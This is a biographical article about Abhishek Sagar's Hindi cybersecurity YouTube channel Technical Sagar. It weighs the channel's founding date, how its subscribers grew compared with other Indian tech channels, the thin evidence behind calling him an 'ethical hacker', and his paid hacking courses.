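# Abhishek Sagar and the Hindi YouTube channel Technical Sagar

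## Who runs Technical Sagar, and how the channel began (2014 to 2018)

Technical Sagar is a Hindi-language YouTube channel about cybersecurity, hacking and online fraud. Its host, Abhishek Sagar, also uses the channel's name as his own online. *Top 5 Tech YouTube Channels in India* (2023), by the blogger technosagar420, places the channel in Delhi and lists its subjects as computer security, hacking, technology facts, internet scams and the dark web. This mix is unusual, since most large Indian technology channels review phones and gadgets. When the news broadcaster India TV recommended ten technology YouTubers, probably in late 2018, Sagar's channel was the only one it described as focusing on security.

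An ethical hacker, or white hat, tests computer systems for weaknesses with the owner's permission, so that the owner can fix them. Ethical hackers use the same tools and techniques as criminals, according to the Indian training company HCL GUVI. The dark web consists of websites that people can reach only with special software such as the Tor browser, which hides who runs a site and who visits it. Some journalists and activists use it for privacy, according to an India TV guide (2026), but it also attracts a lot of shady business.

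India TV and technosagar420 both name Abhishek Sagar as the man behind Technical Sagar, and neither gives him the surname Sinha. He is not Sagar Sinha, a finance educator, corporate trainer and business coach whose own YouTube channel had 3.4 million subscribers in March 2024, according to the influencer-marketing platform Qoruz.

### The founding date and the first years

The channel opened on 20 December 2014, according to the blog technosagar420, which is the only source for the date and cites nothing for it. The exact day suggests that the blogger copied the joining date shown on the channel's YouTube page. If so, it is the day Sagar opened the account, and his first video may have come later. Technosagar420 and India TV both list another channel, Geekyranjit, as starting in 2011, which lends some support to the blogger's years, though not to the exact days.

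If the date is right, Sagar started early. The blogger says YouTube's Indian audience was very small in 2015 and much larger in 2016, but gives no figures. The blogger also dates Technical Guruji and Technology Gyan, which later far outgrew Sagar's channel, to October and November 2015.

What Sagar published in his first years is undocumented, and it is unclear whether the channel dealt with security from the start. "Technical" is common in the names of Hindi technology channels (Technical Guruji and Sharmaji Technical both review phones), so the name is weak evidence of his original plans.

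How he got into hacking is also unclear. No interview or first-hand account has come to light, though he may well have told the story in one of his videos. The closest is a short entry in *Top Cybersecurity Experts in 2025*, a list by Favikon, which sells influencer-marketing software. The entry describes him as a "self-taught white hat hacker" who has been learning and teaching for over 13 years, but cites no source.

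Favikon had used the same words in its 2024 list and evidently did not update them, so that figure gives only the latest date he could have started. If Sagar really had more than 13 years of experience in 2024, he began in 2011 or earlier, at least three years before the channel opened. It is not known how he taught himself or whether he had paid work in computing before YouTube.

### The first audience figure

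India TV reported that the channel had almost 1.4 million subscribers, the earliest known figure for its audience. A subscriber count is the number of YouTube accounts that follow a channel. It does not measure viewers, since subscribers may never watch a video and anyone can watch without subscribing. YouTube excludes closed accounts and those it identifies as spam, according to Google's *Check your YouTube subscriber count*.

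India TV's subscriber figure for another channel, Technical Guruji, helps to date its list. India TV gave that channel 9.4 million subscribers. *Gaurav Chaudhary*, an encyclopedia article on the channel's host, cites a story from the news agency ANI, dated 20 June 2019, about the channel reaching 13 million, so India TV's figure must be older.

The list's date can be roughly estimated from Technical Guruji's growth. Between October 2015 and June 2019 the channel gained about 300,000 subscribers a month on average. At that pace the last 3.6 million would have taken a year, which would date the list to the middle of 2018. If the channel was growing faster than its average by then, as successful channels often do, the list would be more recent. Late 2018 is a reasonable estimate, but nothing confirms it.

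If that dating is right, Sagar took about four years to reach 1.4 million subscribers, an average of just under 30,000 a month. His growth may have been steady or may have come mostly from a few popular videos. Sharmaji Technical had the same number of subscribers at that point, and Geekyranjit had 2.2 million. Technical Guruji, which opened ten months after Sagar's channel by the blogger's dates, had nearly seven times his following. Sagar's count had roughly doubled to 2.96 million by April 2023.

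### The description "ethical hacker"

India TV calls Sagar a "known Ethical Hacker", and technosagar420 and Favikon use almost the same words. None of the three gives any grounds for the description, and all of them could have taken it from Sagar himself, so they may not be independent sources for it.

Favikon's entries read like condensed social media biographies. In the 2025 list, one creator's entry includes an email address for collaborations and another's includes an offer of paid promotion. If Favikon condensed Sagar's entry from his own social media profile, "self-taught white hat hacker" is his description of himself. His place on a list of "experts" isn't evidence of hacking skill, because Favikon scores creators on things like engagement, growth and activity across several platforms, not on their ability to find flaws in computer systems.

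Outsiders can check for evidence of ethical hacking. Some practitioners hold certificates such as Certified Ethical Hacker, which requires an exam. A certificate shows that the holder has studied the subject, but not that anyone has hired them to test a system.

Credit for a reported flaw is better evidence, because it comes from the organisation whose system had the problem. Many companies name the people who have reported weaknesses to them, often on a page called a hall of fame. *Guardians of the Grid*, a set of profiles from the Indian government's policy think tank, NITI Aayog, includes Muneeb Amin Bhat, a 22-year-old from Kulgam in Kashmir. Bhat appears in the halls of fame of Apple and NASA and discovered a major flaw in Apple's iCloud service in 2023. He is also self-taught, so a hacker can build a public record without formal training.

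Named clients would also help. The founder of the training company Defronix Cyber Security, another Indian who teaches the subject on YouTube, mentions training professionals from Oracle, TCS and Deloitte in a biography for IIT Guwahati's *About The Speaker*. This is also a self-description, and it concerns teaching rather than testing, but someone could check it with the companies it names.

The profiles of Sagar by India TV, technosagar420 and Favikon mention no certificate, no credited report and no client whose systems he tested. Favikon does give such details for other people. Its 2024 list says Ben Sadeghipour had hacked into Apple, Airbnb and Lyft, and its 2025 list identifies Lukas Stefanko as a malware analyst at the security company ESET. Favikon mentions Sagar's courses, a firm he heads called Sagar Web Solutions, and his singing, acting and mimicry.

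These are all short popular profiles, so the omissions are weak evidence against him. Sagar may hold a certificate or have reported security flaws that the profiles left out. He clearly teaches hacking and online safety in public, and he had a large Hindi-speaking following by the end of the 2010s. It remains unconfirmed whether he has also tested other people's systems with their permission, which is what the term means.

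## The channel's audience, courses and public work since 2019

Technical Sagar had 2.96 million subscribers in April 2023, according to the personal blog technosagar420. This is the latest known figure, and it is probably accurate, since the count was public on the channel's YouTube page.

### Growth up to 2023

India TV's *Top Technology YouTubers you should follow*, probably from late 2018, gives the only earlier figure, "almost 1.4 million" subscribers. If that date is right, Sagar gained about 1.56 million subscribers over the next four and a half years or so, or just under 30,000 a month, almost the same as his average for the first four years. If the list is from mid-2018 instead, his growth slowed a little, from about 33,000 a month to about 27,000. Two figures can't show whether he gained subscribers steadily or in bursts.

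Two other Indian channels appear on both lists.

| Channel | India TV, probably late 2018 | technosagar420, April 2023 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical Guruji | 9.4 million | 22.9 million | 144% |
| Technical Sagar | 1.4 million | 2.96 million | 111% |
| Geekyranjit | 2.2 million | over 3 million | at least 36% |

Technical Guruji, the largest Hindi technology channel on either list, grew somewhat faster than Technical Sagar. Technical Sagar went from having about 15% as many subscribers as Technical Guruji to about 13%, and the gap widened from 8 million to nearly 20 million.

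Sagar did gain on Geekyranjit, an English-language channel that reviews phones. The blogger's "over 3 million" is vague, but even 3.9 million would mean that Geekyranjit grew by less than 80%. The comparison slightly favors Sagar because it leaves out the Hindi channel of Geekyranjit's host, Ranjit Kumar. That channel opened in 2016 and had 3.32 million subscribers by 2023, more than Technical Sagar.

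TechChip, which also teaches ethical hacking in Hindi, is a fairer comparison than channels that review phones, which can appeal to anyone about to buy one. It had 429,000 subscribers in May 2025, according to *TechChip YouTube Channel Stats* from vidIQ, a company that sells analytics tools to YouTube creators. Sagar had about seven times as many two years earlier, although his channel is less than two years older. TechChip concentrates on practical skills, such as testing networks and using Kali Linux, an operating system for security work. Sagar also covers scams and the dark web, which viewers can follow without technical knowledge, and this may explain part of the difference.

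### After April 2023

Technical Guruji's subscriber growth almost stopped after 2023. vidIQ's *Technical Guruji YouTube Stats* lists 23.7 million subscribers at the start of November 2026, only 800,000 more than in April 2023. The channel gained under 20,000 a month over that period, compared with roughly 250,000 a month between the two earlier lists.

It is unclear whether the same happened to Sagar. At his old pace he would have had about 4.2 million subscribers by November 2026. If his channel had grown only in proportion to Technical Guruji, he would have had just under 3.1 million. He could also have lost subscribers.

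There is one weak sign that the channel's subscriber growth has slowed. The last 14 channels in *Top 100 Technology YouTube Channels*, a ranking by the marketing agency Infidigit based on vidIQ's figures, have between 3.85 million and 4.37 million subscribers. Technical Sagar is not among them, though at its earlier rate of growth it would have reached that range in late 2025.

But the ranking is undated, so it may be older than that. Sagar's channel may also count as something other than technology. vidIQ puts TechChip under "Lifestyle", despite its subject.

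### Subscribers and viewing

In July 2014, five months before Sagar's channel is thought to have opened, YouTube told creators in its announcement *making sure your subscribers count* (2014) that a subscription is a sign that people like a channel and want to see more of it. YouTube also promised a new process to make subscriber counts more accurate. A subscription shows that someone was interested when they subscribed, but many people later lose interest without unsubscribing.

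The public figures are also rounded. Google says creators can see their subscriber count in real time, while everyone else sees a shortened version. For a channel of Technical Guruji's size, the public figure moves in steps of 100,000. vidIQ shows the channel losing 100,000 subscribers in March 2026 and then staying level for seven months. The real loss in March may have been much smaller, and the count may have changed by tens of thousands since. Technical Sagar's figure of 2.96 million is more precise, to about the nearest 10,000.

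Subscriber counts and views are only loosely related, which matters more than rounding. Technical Guruji's monthly views fell from 32.6 million in September 2026 to 16.7 million in October, while its subscriber count was 23.7 million at the end of both months. Over the 12 months to October, it had about 198 million views and no net change in subscribers.

At least 7 million subscribers watched nothing on the channel in October, even if each of the month's 16.7 million views came from a different subscriber. The real number was almost certainly higher, because some people watch several videos and some viewers don't subscribe. A video posted on 1 November had about 31,000 views after ten hours, roughly one for every 770 subscribers.

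No figures for Technical Sagar's views have been found, so the size of its active audience is unknown. Technical Guruji's ratio of views to subscribers may not apply to it, because Technical Guruji is much larger and covers a different subject.

### The hacking courses

Sagar has sold courses for people who want to learn hacking. technosagar420 told readers in 2023 that they could buy them, and Favikon's short profile of him also mentions courses. Their titles, contents, prices, launch dates and enrollment numbers are undocumented, and it is unclear whether he still sells any.

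The blogger praises the channel for "valuable and real content" and for covering scams and frauds that other channels often leave out. But the entry advises readers not to buy any course, because YouTube has plenty of free videos that teach hacking.

The blogger objects to paid hacking courses in general, but doesn't claim to have taken one of Sagar's and says nothing about their quality.

A beginner could learn a good deal from free material. TechChip alone had 554 videos by May 2025 and, according to its channel description, offers lessons in Hindi on Wi-Fi security, website security and Linux.

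Even so, a paid course can be worth buying if it organizes the material well, includes exercises or gives students someone to ask when they get stuck. It is unknown whether Sagar's courses did any of this, and their value for money can't be judged without knowing the price. There is no known reply from him to the blogger's advice, and he may never have seen it.

### Other channels, media appearances and recent work

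No second channel run by Sagar has been found. technosagar420 names at least one extra channel for each of the other four creators on the list, including some for vlogs, short videos and other languages, but none for Sagar. This suggests that he had no well-known second channel in April 2023, though the blogger may have missed one, and Sagar could have started one since.

India TV, the only news organisation known to have covered Sagar, recommended his channel but did not quote him. No interview or podcast with him has turned up, though interviews in Hindi or on other people's YouTube channels could easily exist.

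The latest sign of activity is his place on Favikon's 2025 list of cybersecurity creators. Activity counts towards Favikon's scores, so he was probably still posting on at least one platform around then. The entry doesn't describe his posts, and no dated video or post of his from 2025 or 2026 has been found, so the subjects he has covered in those years are unknown. The entry also reuses earlier text, which makes it poor evidence that he still runs Sagar Web Solutions.
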